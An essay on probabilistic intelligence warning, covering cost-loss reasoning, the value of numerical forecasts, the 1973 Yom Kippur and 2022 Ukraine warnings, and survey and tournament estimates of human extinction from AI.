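If probability had been all that mattered, al-Kibar would have been the better target. Michael Hayden, the CIA director, told President Bush that "of course" the reactor was part of a weapons programme. But Hayden's analysts could find no plant for extracting plutonium and no work on a weapon, so he could give this judgement only "with low confidence". Bush had promised to strike first only against imminent threats, and he decided that he couldn't justify an attack. (Israel bombed the site later that year.)

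Hayden's briefing combined near-certainty with low confidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser show that the two can be consistent, though the NIU research note treats them as a contradiction. A doctor can be nearly certain, before running any tests, that a patient doesn't have a rare disease, because hardly anyone has it. Her probability is sound even though she has little evidence about this patient. The distinction between probability and confidence matters most when a government must justify itself to others, as Grabo argued about the Cuban missiles.

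Responsiveness affects when to act. At al-Kibar, the reactor was years away from producing material for a bomb, and the CIA had good ways to keep watching it. At Abbottabad, officials had run out of useful ways to collect intelligence by spring 2011, and each week of waiting gave bin Laden another chance to notice the surveillance and leave.

### Two estimates of 50%

Suppose analysts warn a minister of a 50% chance that terrorists will attack a port in the coming weeks. Closing the port would cost $40 million and avert a loss of $100 million. The chance of attack exceeds the threshold C/L (cost divided by loss), which is 40%, so closing the port is better than doing nothing. Each day of waiting costs $5 million on average, because the terrorists might strike first.

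In one version of the case, the analysts have exhausted their sources. Closing the port costs $40 million today and $45 million tomorrow, so the minister should close it today.

In another version, technicians expect to unlock a captured phone by tomorrow, and its messages will show for certain whether the plot is real. If the minister waits, there is a 50% chance that she will have to spend the $40 million, for an average of $20 million. The delay adds $5 million, which brings the expected cost of waiting to $25 million, so she should wait.

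The probability is 50% in both versions, so that number alone wouldn't show her what she most needs to know, which is whether new information could move the probability across the threshold. A rating of "moderate confidence" wouldn't show her this either. If the phone could only shift the estimate to 45% or 55%, she would close the port in either case, and the day's delay would waste $5 million.

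Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that analysts could have told Obama, for example, that they were 70% sure bin Laden was there and that, within a month, they had a 35% chance of confirming this, a 15% chance of ruling it out and a 50% chance of learning nothing. Analysts can check such figures for consistency, because the possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to the present one: 0.35 × 100% + 0.15 × 0% + 0.50 × 70% = 70%. Analysts who expect their estimate to rise next month should therefore raise it now.

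Officials seem to respond to these distinctions. Friedman and Zeckhauser presented 223 officials at the US National War College with three imaginary decisions, including a hostage rescue, and randomly varied the probability and the three parts of confidence. The officials rated, on a seven-point scale, whether decision-makers should gather more information before acting. The average rating was 4.3 when analysts agreed with each other and didn't expect to learn more. It was between 5.0 and 5.3 when analysts disagreed or thought their estimate could change. Disagreement made officials more inclined to wait even when the analysts said that waiting was unlikely to change the estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser find this sensible, but in the port example waiting would cost $5 million a day.

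### How much accuracy rounding loses

All of this assumes that the numbers contain real information. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, doubts that they do. He asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance apart from the analyst's greater conviction.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), using 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a band and measured how much worse the Brier score became. If the last few percentage points were noise, rounding would not worsen the scores, and it might even improve them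 by making overconfident forecasts less extreme.

| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters, average | All forecasters, median | Superforecasters, average | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence scale | 0.7% worse | 0.9% worse | 6% worse | 2% worse |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% worse | 1.2% worse | 40% worse | 10% worse |
| Three bands | 12% worse | 7% worse | 236% worse | 55% worse |
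| Two bands | 31% worse | 22% worse | 562% worse | 142% worse |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers in each year. Their percentages are so large partly because their scores were already so good. If one of them gives a 1% chance to an event that doesn't happen, the score is 0.0001. With only two bands, the 1% becomes 25% and the score becomes 0.0625, which is 625 times as high.

The table is strong evidence against very coarse language, such as using only "we assess" (in effect, two bands) or giving confidence levels in place of probabilities (three bands). The evidence against the current US scale is much weaker, since that scale reduced the typical forecaster's accuracy by less than 1%. The US scale does better than seven equal bands because its bands are narrow near 0% and 100%.

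But the calculation assumes that readers know the scale and take the midpoint. The experiments by Wintle and colleagues showed that readers often don't, so the loss in practice is probably larger. For an ordinary analyst, most of the benefit of numbers may come from readers understanding them rather than from the extra precision.

Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which works on early warning of mass atrocities, that numbers improved accuracy most for very rare events. The data support this for superforecasters: among their forecasts below 14%, rounding to seven equal bands made the median score 32% worse. For forecasters as a whole, the same rounding slightly improved the median score, and improved it by 7.5% under a different scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. An official should therefore pay attention to the difference between 1% and 4% when the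 forecaster has a good record, and be more doubtful of it otherwise.

This skill doesn't seem limited to mathematicians, and Kent's "poets" could probably learn it. In a 2017 draft of the article, Friedman, Baker and colleagues estimated how many bands each person could use before further precision stopped helping. The average superforecaster could use about 11. An hour's training in probability added about 0.6 of a band and working in a team about 0.5, while education and numeracy had no detectable effect.

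### Real analysts and real officials

The tournament forecasters were volunteers, but Mandel and Barnes (2014) studied working analysts in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*. They scored 1,514 forecasts, each with a numerical probability, that 15 Canadian government analysts made between 2005 and 2011. In 94% of cases, the probability was above 50% for an event that happened or below 50% for one that did not. The forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

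The analysts' probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 13 percentage points on average, mostly because the analysts were too cautious. Mandel and Barnes found they could cut the error to under 5 points by making the forecasts more extreme, for instance by changing 75% to 90%. An agency can make such a correction only if it has recorded numerical forecasts and checked them against outcomes. Mandel and Irwin (2021) report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy.

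The Canadian numbers appeared only in internal versions of the reports, so the study can't show whether they would have helped a minister. A mistake from 1961 suggests they might have. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success, but they told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report thought people would take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy took it as favourable and approved the invasion, which failed.

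The most common official reason for avoiding numbers is the worry that a figure will seem so scientific that officials act rashly. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this on 407 national security officials and 3,017 members of the public in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). People who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions, and more willing to gather further information, than people who read verbal ones. This is good evidence against the worry.

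In the same experiments, however, using numbers made participants more overconfident when they had to estimate probabilities themselves, and the effect was strongest among the least accurate. Training may reduce this. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found overconfidence among 1,894 national security officials, and two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. The Canadian analysts were underconfident, which Mandel and Barnes think may be because the analysts had to defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and readers.

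### How far the evidence reaches

The tournament forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed. Tetlock and Mellers (2014) point out in *Judging political judgment* that 59% of the Canadian forecasts covered less than six months and 96% less than a year. In Tetlock's earlier study, experts did worst on long-range questions, which were often about events five years or more ahead.

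Tetlock and Mellers also suspect that many of the Canadian questions were easy, since more than half of the forecasts earned nearly perfect scores. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up with 2,013 scored forecasts, found similar accuracy and no sign that easy questions explained it. But a good average can hide a disastrous miss, because the Brier score weights a missed catastrophe the same as any other error. Tetlock and Mellers remark that analysts whose only mistake was about World War III shouldn't expect public praise.

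This evidence doesn't cover conditional warnings either. About 15% of the judgements in the Canadian reports had the form "if X happens, then Y is likely". The analysts didn't assign numbers to these, so Mandel and Barnes couldn't score them.

For most of the questions in these studies, forecasters could also look up precedents, such as how often incumbents win elections or how fast China's economy had been growing. Friedman and Zeckhauser's logic still holds for a danger decades away, since a minister who must choose now will act as if the probability were above or below her threshold. But these studies don't establish whether an expert who says 4% knows anything that an expert who says 2% doesn't, especially about human extinction from AI, which has no comparable precedents.

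## War warnings in 1973 and 2022

Intelligence analysts guard against surprise attack by drawing up lists of indicators and watching for them. This work, called indications and warning, doesn't require anyone to state a probability.

*A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* (Grabo, 1972) traces the method to the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948. It repeats a story that President Truman, worried by conflicting reports about Soviet plans, asked who was keeping track of the indications. By early 1949 at least two small groups in the US government were doing so. By the spring of 1950 both groups were gravely concerned that the Communist countries were preparing to attack somewhere, as North Korea did when it invaded South Korea on 25 June. However, the groups' informal reports probably never reached a policymaker.

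Within weeks the agencies had set up a joint committee, which became the Watch Committee in January 1951. It met weekly and from 1954 had its own full-time staff, the National Indications Center. Specialists across the agencies reviewed the lists of indicators, and the United States, Britain and Canada agreed on some of them. The committee lasted until 1975, according to Grabo's *Warning Intelligence* (1987), and responsibility for warning eventually passed to a single senior official.

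### Why analysts can't just count indicators

An indicator list gives analysts a set of questions, such as whether the enemy is mobilising, whether units have left their bases for forward positions, whether the army is requisitioning transport, and whether it has imposed unusual secrecy. Although a clerk could in principle tick off the answers and raise the alarm at a certain total, Grabo insisted in *Anticipating Surprise* and her earlier work that warning was a judgement.

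One reason is that countries prepare for war in different ways. Germany signed a pact with the Soviet Union about a week before the Second World War began, and almost everyone understood that it meant war. Japan avoided any such political sign before Pearl Harbor because it needed surprise. The Soviet Union hid its plan to put missiles in Cuba in 1962, but it made its anger at Czechoslovakia obvious before invading in 1968.

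A neighbour that puts its forces on alert may be preparing to attack or responding to manoeuvres on this side of the border, so analysts also need to know what their own government is doing. Several reports that seem to confirm each other may come from one source. The number of new indications may fall just before an attack, because an army can finish its most visible troop movements well before its supplies arrive.

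Analysts therefore need a view of what the enemy wants and what risks it will take. Grabo thought this was often the main difference between people who saw an attack coming and people who didn't. She also wrote that all warning judgements are assessments of probability, however analysts word them.

A sound judgement is also useless if nobody believes it. Grabo recalls a meeting where someone pointed out that indications analysts had correctly forecast both the North Korean attack and China's later entry into the Korean War. A newcomer replied that they couldn't have done a very good job, "because no one believed" them.

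### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

*Pearl Harbor*, by the American historian Roberta Wohlstetter (1962), is the classic account of how a government can have plenty of evidence and still be surprised. It distinguishes signals, which are evidence of what the enemy will do, from noise, the mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence around them, including signs of attacks that never come.

Before December 1941, US intelligence had evidence that Japan might attack Pearl Harbor, but also evidence pointing to Siberia, the Panama Canal and the Philippines. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* adds that earlier alarms had made the US less alert, and that US planners had trouble believing Japan would start a war it couldn't hope to win.

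Individual signals had ordinary explanations too. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* describes how the Japanese fleet kept radio silence as it sailed towards Hawaii, while stations on land sent false messages. A US naval intelligence officer assumed the silent aircraft carriers were still in Japanese waters. About an hour before the attack, radar operators on Oahu detected the incoming planes, and the duty officer took them for American bombers arriving from the mainland.

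In the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling blamed the surprise at Pearl Harbor on a "poverty of expectations", meaning that officials had worried about familiar dangers rather than likely ones. But some of them had expected an attack there. American war games had opened with carrier aircraft attacking Pearl Harbor, and in December 1940 the admiral commanding naval forces in Hawaii warned that Japan would probably strike there first. A year later, the commanders in Hawaii were still waiting for clearer evidence.

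### Israel's theory of Egypt

Israel captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt in 1967, and the two armies then faced each other across the Suez Canal. Israel depended heavily on reservists, and its defence plans assumed that intelligence would give 48 hours' notice of an attack, enough time to call them up and move them to the border.

Israeli Military Intelligence had a theory, later known as "the Concept", about when that attack might come. Under this theory, Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel and enough Scud missiles to deter Israel from striking deep inside Egypt. Syria would not go to war without Egypt. The theory was reasonable, partly because Egyptian military doctrine, which followed the Soviet model, called for opening a war by bombing the enemy's air force. Major General Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, therefore watched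 Egypt's airfields and judged that its air force could not be ready before the winter of 1973.

Zeira didn't know that the Egyptians had abandoned the doctrine. They had studied Israel's air defences, decided that they would lose too many aircraft in a bombing campaign, and planned to send ground forces across the canal instead.

According to the usual account, Israel had already had one false alarm that year. In the spring it received reports that Egypt was planning to attack in May. Zeira thought war unlikely, but the army's chief of staff, David Elazar, took the threat more seriously, and Israel raised its readiness and called up some reservists at considerable expense. When no attack came, Zeira's reputation rose, and Israel's leaders were more reluctant to pay for another mobilisation in October.

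*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* rejects much of this story. It cites minutes from the time, which indicate that neither the government nor the general staff thought war was imminent that spring. They were preparing for the medium and long term, and they called up the reserves for the Independence Day parade. If so, October 1973 is a much weaker example of crying wolf than people usually think.

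Even on the usual account, the absence of an attack in May 1973 was only modest evidence that Zeira was the better judge. Suppose Zeira had put the chance of an attack at 10% and Elazar had put it at 50%. Peace would then have been 90% likely if Zeira was right and 50% likely if Elazar was. A minister who had previously found the two men equally credible should have raised the probability that Zeira was right from 50% to about 64%. That would have justified giving Zeira's view a little more weight while still listening to Elazar.

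A warning can also be correct when analysts issue it and still look false later. Grabo's example is Hitler's attack on western Europe, which he postponed repeatedly, often at the last minute. Some of the warnings came from a senior German intelligence officer who was informing the Dutch military attaché in Berlin. After so many apparent false alarms, neither the Dutch nor the French alerted their forces for the real attack on 10 May 1940. Better intelligence can make this problem worse, because the enemy has more time to change a plan when analysts discover it earlier.

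### The first week of October 1973

Israel saw most of Egypt's preparations for the 1973 war, but nearly all of them had a harmless explanation, which Egypt had worked to provide. According to *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Egypt had held exercises near the Suez Canal every year since the late 1960s, partly to get Israeli analysts used to seeing troops there.

| What Israel saw | The harmless explanation | What Egypt was doing |
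|---|---|---|
| Purchases of Soviet aircraft and missiles from late 1972 | Egypt was rearming but still lacked what it needed for war | Equipping itself for a more limited attack |
| Troops gathering near the canal | The annual exercise | Using the exercise as cover |
| A call-up of reservists for four divisions, about a week before the war | Part of the exercise | Mobilising |
| An announcement on 4 October that 20,000 reservists could go home | The exercise was ending | Deceiving Israel |
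| No sign of a coming bombing campaign at the airfields | Egypt wasn't ready | Planning a ground attack |

Prime Minister Golda Meir discussed the situation with ministers and generals on 3 October. Zeira's deputy, Brigadier General Aryeh Shalev, told them a joint Egyptian and Syrian war did not seem likely to him. According to *Israel: What Went Wrong on October 6?*, which reproduces a partial report of the later inquiry, nobody present disagreed. Meir decided to put the matter to the full cabinet after the Yom Kippur holiday, on Sunday 7 October.

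Over the next two days the Soviet Union began flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria. This was a much better indicator than the troop movements, because a country has no need to evacuate families before an ally's exercise.

On 5 October, Military Intelligence circulated a document that listed the signs of war in detail. In paragraph 40 it conceded that Egypt's deployment at the canal looked like preparation for an attack, but it judged that Egypt's view of the military balance had not changed. It therefore rated the probability that Egypt intended to resume fighting as "low". Five of the six senior analysts who worked on Egypt and Syria thought that war was certain or highly likely, but the people who received the document didn't know this. As in the Yugoslavia estimate, a single phrase concealed a serious disagreement from readers.

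Zeira changed his mind early on Saturday 6 October, after further reports, and concluded that war would break out that day. Meir approved a mobilisation at 9.05 that morning. Egypt and Syria attacked at about two in the afternoon, so the reservists had about five hours' notice rather than 48.

### What went wrong

The government appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of Israel's Supreme Court. It heard 58 witnesses over 140 sessions, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. It recommended dismissing Zeira, Shalev and two other intelligence officers, and also called for Elazar's removal. Meir resigned soon after the interim report came out in April 1974.

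The commission blamed the Concept, which had led the analysts to start with a prior probability of war that was far too low. The theory also influenced which indicators they looked for. Because they expected a war to begin with air strikes, they watched the airfields closely, and what they saw there reassured them. A longer list of indicators based on the same theory would not have helped much.

Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* questions this explanation and points out that nobody can plan without working assumptions. The Concept was a reasonable assumption in 1972, but Zeira and his deputy don't seem to have decided in advance what evidence would make them give it up, and people who offered such evidence got little encouragement. Keinon reports in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* that one intelligence officer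 was reprimanded for predicting a Syrian attack.

Most of the indicators fit an exercise, so a better theory of Egypt's intentions would not have solved the whole problem. If Egypt moved troops to the canal every autumn, another autumn movement was weak evidence of war, whatever analysts believed. Much of the Egyptian army also thought it was on an exercise. The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War* cites Israeli figures, based on prisoners of war, for how few officers knew about the attack two days beforehand. Analysts studying those officers' behaviour would have seen men preparing for manoeuvres. To tell the difference, they needed to look for events that happen before a war but not before an exercise, such as the evacuation of the Soviet families.

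Others besides the analysts were at fault. The Agranat Commission (1974) criticised an unjustified delay in mobilising, and found that Elazar should already have recommended a partial mobilisation on the information he had, despite the official estimate of "low".

This follows from the cost-loss rule. If a partial mobilisation would have cost one-fiftieth of the losses it would have prevented in a war, it was worth ordering at any probability of war above 2%, and few people would use "low" to mean less than 2%. Grabo makes the same point about Pearl Harbor, writing that the navy would probably have dispersed its fleet if analysts had given even a 10% chance of an attack there in early December 1941. Israel's leaders seem to have treated "low probability" as enough to decide whether to prepare, but they also needed to know how low it was and to compare that with the cost of calling up the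 reserves.

US intelligence agencies, like Israel's, misjudged the situation before the 1973 war. Batchelder's *Combating Surprise* quotes a US post-mortem that described the US agencies' analysis as "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong".

### The warnings about Ukraine

In the autumn of 2021, US and British intelligence saw Russia assembling forces near Ukraine. Russia had done the same that spring and then announced a withdrawal, so sceptics could point to a recent false alarm.

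The warning signs kept getting worse before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* arranges them by how close they were to the invasion. Russian leaders had openly stated their claims on Ukraine. Russia then moved large forces to the border from its central and western military districts. By 19 February 2022 it was setting up field hospitals near the border. Governments often move tanks to frighten a neighbour, but they have less reason to set up field hospitals if they don't expect casualties.

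The two governments also published much of what they believed Russia was planning. In December, US officials said that Russia could attack early in the new year with up to 175,000 troops. In January, Britain's Foreign Office said that Moscow was considering Yevhen Murayev, a former Ukrainian member of parliament, to lead a puppet government in Kyiv. In February, US officials described a plan to film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext for war. These disclosures gave other governments a scenario to prepare for, and some details were specific enough to check.

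The United States also gave Russia conditional warnings. William Burns, the director of the CIA, flew to Moscow in November to tell Russian officials what Washington had seen. In December President Biden told President Putin that the United States and its allies would respond to an attack with strong economic measures.

If Putin had backed down, sceptics would have called the invasion forecast a false alarm, even though the warnings might have stopped him. This makes it hard to judge a warning system by its record. Grabo complained that people rarely notice warning successes, because nobody can prove that a forecast averted a disaster.

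### Who believed them

Germany and France did not expect the invasion. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when it began and had to leave by road. General Thierry Burkhard, the chief of the French defence staff, said afterwards that his country's services had thought conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options. Many Europeans also remembered the false American claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003, which made the correct warning about Ukraine less convincing.

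The French reasoned much as the Israelis had in 1973. Analysts in both countries could see the troops but believed the other side would not think an attack worthwhile. Grabo calls this "mirror-imaging", which means assuming that foreign leaders will behave as we would, and that an action we consider irrational is therefore unlikely. The French were right that the war would do Russia enormous harm, but they wrongly assumed that Putin thought so too.

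President Zelensky of Ukraine complained in late January that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting the economy. His concern was reasonable because investors and airlines can respond to a public warning long before an invasion. Ukrainian officials also doubted that Russia had enough troops in place to take and hold the country. A government that expects only a limited attack in the east will prepare differently from one that expects an assault on its capital.

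### What the warnings achieved

Some preparation did follow. Britain sent anti-tank missiles to Ukraine in January, and the United States moved troops to Poland and other allies in February. But a former US intelligence officer argues in The Cipher Brief that most governments did far too little. They imposed the most serious sanctions and substantially increased weapons deliveries only after Russian forces had crossed the border. The officer was then running intelligence for a large company, which believed its team's warning and moved its people before the invasion.

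The criticism is stronger for weapons than for sanctions. Governments were threatening sanctions to deter Putin, and if they had imposed them in January, he would have had less to lose by attacking. The comparison with the company is also a little unfair, because a business can move its employees without provoking an attack. Grabo points out that a government that mobilises may deter an attack, but may also provoke one the enemy had not yet decided to make.

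The agencies that predicted the invasion were badly wrong about what followed. US officials expected Kyiv to fall within days, but it didn't. In March 2022 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, General Scott Berrier, told senators that he had been wrong to question the Ukrainians' will to fight. Analysts could photograph tanks and field hospitals but had no comparable way to observe how hard people would resist.

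This second error mattered because officials were deciding how much help to send. An official who is 95% sure that a country will be invaded but expects it to collapse within a week has little reason to send weapons that its soldiers would need months to learn to use.

### Can warning failures be prevented?

In a 1978 article, the American political scientist Richard Betts argued that intelligence failures are inevitable. He thought most major failures came from the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates, rather than from analysts missing the relevant evidence. He also doubted the usual remedies. Officials stop taking seriously analysts who always present the worst case, and they may learn to discount appointed devil's advocates, since disagreeing is their job.

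An agency also cannot solve the problem by raising the alarm more readily. *The US Continues to Lose Wars Because No One Listens* quotes Betts's remark that "making warning systems more sensitive reduces sensitivity". Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose an agency watches a hostile country for 1,000 weeks, and in 10 of them the country is preparing to attack. The agency can use a strict rule, which requires many indications before it raises the alarm, or a sensitive rule, which requires few.

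| | Strict rule | Sensitive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Real preparations detected, out of 10 | 6 | 9 |
| False alarms in the other 990 weeks | about 20 | about 150 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 23% | 6% |

If officials respond to every alarm, the sensitive rule is better at preventing surprise. But suppose they respond to all 26 alarms under the strict rule, and to only half the alarms under the sensitive rule because they are tired of false ones. They would then act on an average of 4.5 of the 10 real preparations under the sensitive rule, compared with 6 under the strict rule. The sensitive rule protects the country better only if officials keep responding to more than two-thirds of its alarms.

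Israel's later experience supports Betts's pessimism about reform. The Agranat Commission concluded that intelligence analysis should make more room for dissenting opinions. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* reports that members of Israel's Unit 8200 later obtained a Hamas plan for the October 2023 attack and dismissed it as "aspirational" and "totally imaginative". According to a review by the Federation of American Scientists (2007), Betts still held in *Enemies of Intelligence* (2007) that even the best intelligence systems would have big failures, and he recommended small reforms over ambitious ones.

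Grabo disagreed with the claim that warning failures are inevitable. In past failures, she nearly always found significant indications that analysts had ignored, misjudged or failed to present convincingly. She added that there was probably always someone who had been right but hadn't received a proper hearing. Such dissenters are weaker evidence that failures are avoidable than they seem, because in a large agency someone is likely to predict war in most crises, including those that end peacefully. Historians look for the lone dissenter after a surprise attack, but hardly anyone looks for people who predicted wars that didn't happen.

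The two positions are easier to reconcile than they appear. In *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, Wirtz (2024) draws from Betts's work the paradox that accurate signals are always available before a major failure, yet failures are inevitable. Each warning failure might have been preventable on its own, even if no agency could prevent all of them.

Governments can still reduce the damage. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues that warnings fall on a spectrum from success to complete failure, a view that fits the Ukrainian case well. Proctor (2024), in a study for the US National Intelligence University, treats the response as part of the warning process, so an agency's job doesn't end when it delivers an accurate report.

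The former officer writing in The Cipher Brief identifies three obstacles between a warning and a decision. An official who acts on a false alarm suffers visible personal consequences, while the blame for ignoring a true one is shared across the whole government. Many officials have had little training in using probabilistic warnings. And usually nobody has the job of turning a warning into action. The officer recommends giving someone that job, rehearsing decisions before a crisis, and defending officials who acted sensibly on a warning that didn't come true. The first two require few resources. The third is much harder, since a politician who has just paid for an unnecessary mobilisation will be looking for someone to blame.

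Officials can also match the size of the response to the strength of the warning. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an analyst who must decide whether to alert a leader now or wait until the situation is clearer. The decision is easier if an early alert commits the leader only to a small step. In the example above, a government could cancel soldiers' leave whenever the sensitive rule raised an alarm, and call up reservists only when the strict rule did. It would cancel leave unnecessarily about 150 times, but call up reservists unnecessarily only about 20 times. Israel took a modest step of this kind shortly before the 1973 war by sending more tanks and artillery to the Golan Heights, on the Syrian front, even though its intelligence service thought war unlikely.

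## Estimates of human extinction from AI

Researchers who want to know how likely AI is to cause human extinction have mostly asked people for their estimates, because there is no past case to study. Analysts who warned of attacks by Egypt or Russia, by contrast, could count troops and compare what they saw with earlier wars.

### The 2022 tournament

The most elaborate attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Just over half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them online in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters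 with a group of experts, who debated and forecast again.

The organisers wanted to reward accuracy, but forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades. For questions about 2024 and 2030, they promised prizes after those dates. For later dates, they used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will say. They also gave prizes for good written arguments.

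One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the world's population below 5,000, by a given year. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

Members of each group also disagreed widely. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the figures for 2100 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. A quarter of the superforecasters estimated 1% or more, and another quarter gave estimates too close to zero to see on the institute's graph.

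On the US intelligence scale, the experts' 3% is "remote". The superforecasters' 0.38% is below the lowest band, so an analyst would probably have to call it "remote" too. An official who heard the same word for both estimates would think the groups agreed, even though the experts' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'. That difference can change a decision, because a precaution that costs 1% of the loss it averts is worth taking at 3% but not at 0.38%.

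The two groups agreed more about how to allocate resources than about probabilities. Hadshar reports that the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among catastrophic risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share. The only exception came when superforecasters were asked to divide $50 billion as if nobody were yet spending anything on these risks. They put nuclear war first and AI second. An official could have used this agreement to award one more grant without deciding which group had the better probability.

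Months of argument changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they had little reason to fear being embarrassed by forecasts about the distant future. The people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

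The experts may not have been typical of their fields. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* quoted figures from the full report. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in existential risk. The dropout rate was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters.

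Reciprocal scoring has a similar weakness. The fifth of superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's answers gave a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the best fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%. But superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they better predicted the answers of other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other. This makes the low medians weaker evidence that better forecasters see less danger.

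### Surveys since the tournament

The survey of AI researchers that found a median of 5% had a much larger sample. In 2023 Katja Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 15% of those it reached took part. Critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply, but Grace points out in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk. The median was also 5% among people who said they had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

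This answers the critics well, but it raises a doubt about what the 5% means. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines asking a friend for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The friend knows little about volcanoes, feels it would be arrogant to be 99% certain there will be no eruption, and says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. If researchers who have hardly considered the question give the same median as everyone else, some of them may be reasoning like this friend.

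Several newer studies cover other outcomes. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public surveyed in May and June 2026. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites the average forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, as of March 2026.

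| Survey | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% (experts' median) |
| MIT | One type of AI risk kills over a million people, costs over $100 billion or does comparable harm by 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks (experts' mean) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | An AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid (experts' medians) |
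| *The Economics of p(doom)*, citing Metaculus | AI causes human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | About 3% |

The estimates vary mainly because they cover different outcomes. An outcome can count as a catastrophe in the MIT study without killing anyone, while the 2026 panel's definition requires roughly 800 million deaths. Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median answer of around 50% to a version of the 2023 question among the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

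The 2026 panel gave separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress. In the "slow" scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the "rapid" one it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. Unlike a single figure, the separate estimates let an official watch which scenario seems to be unfolding and judge roughly how much more worried to be. If she has to decide before she can tell, she still needs a probability for each scenario. Equal probabilities would put the risk at about 6%.

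### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By 2025 the organisers could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

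| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the same pattern in an experiment that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year the researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' estimates were still too low.

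The experts gave the Olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally about AI progress should therefore now favour the experts by nearly four to one. The other three results also favour the experts, but multiplying all four ratios would double count the evidence, because the results probably reflect the same surprise about how fast AI was improving.

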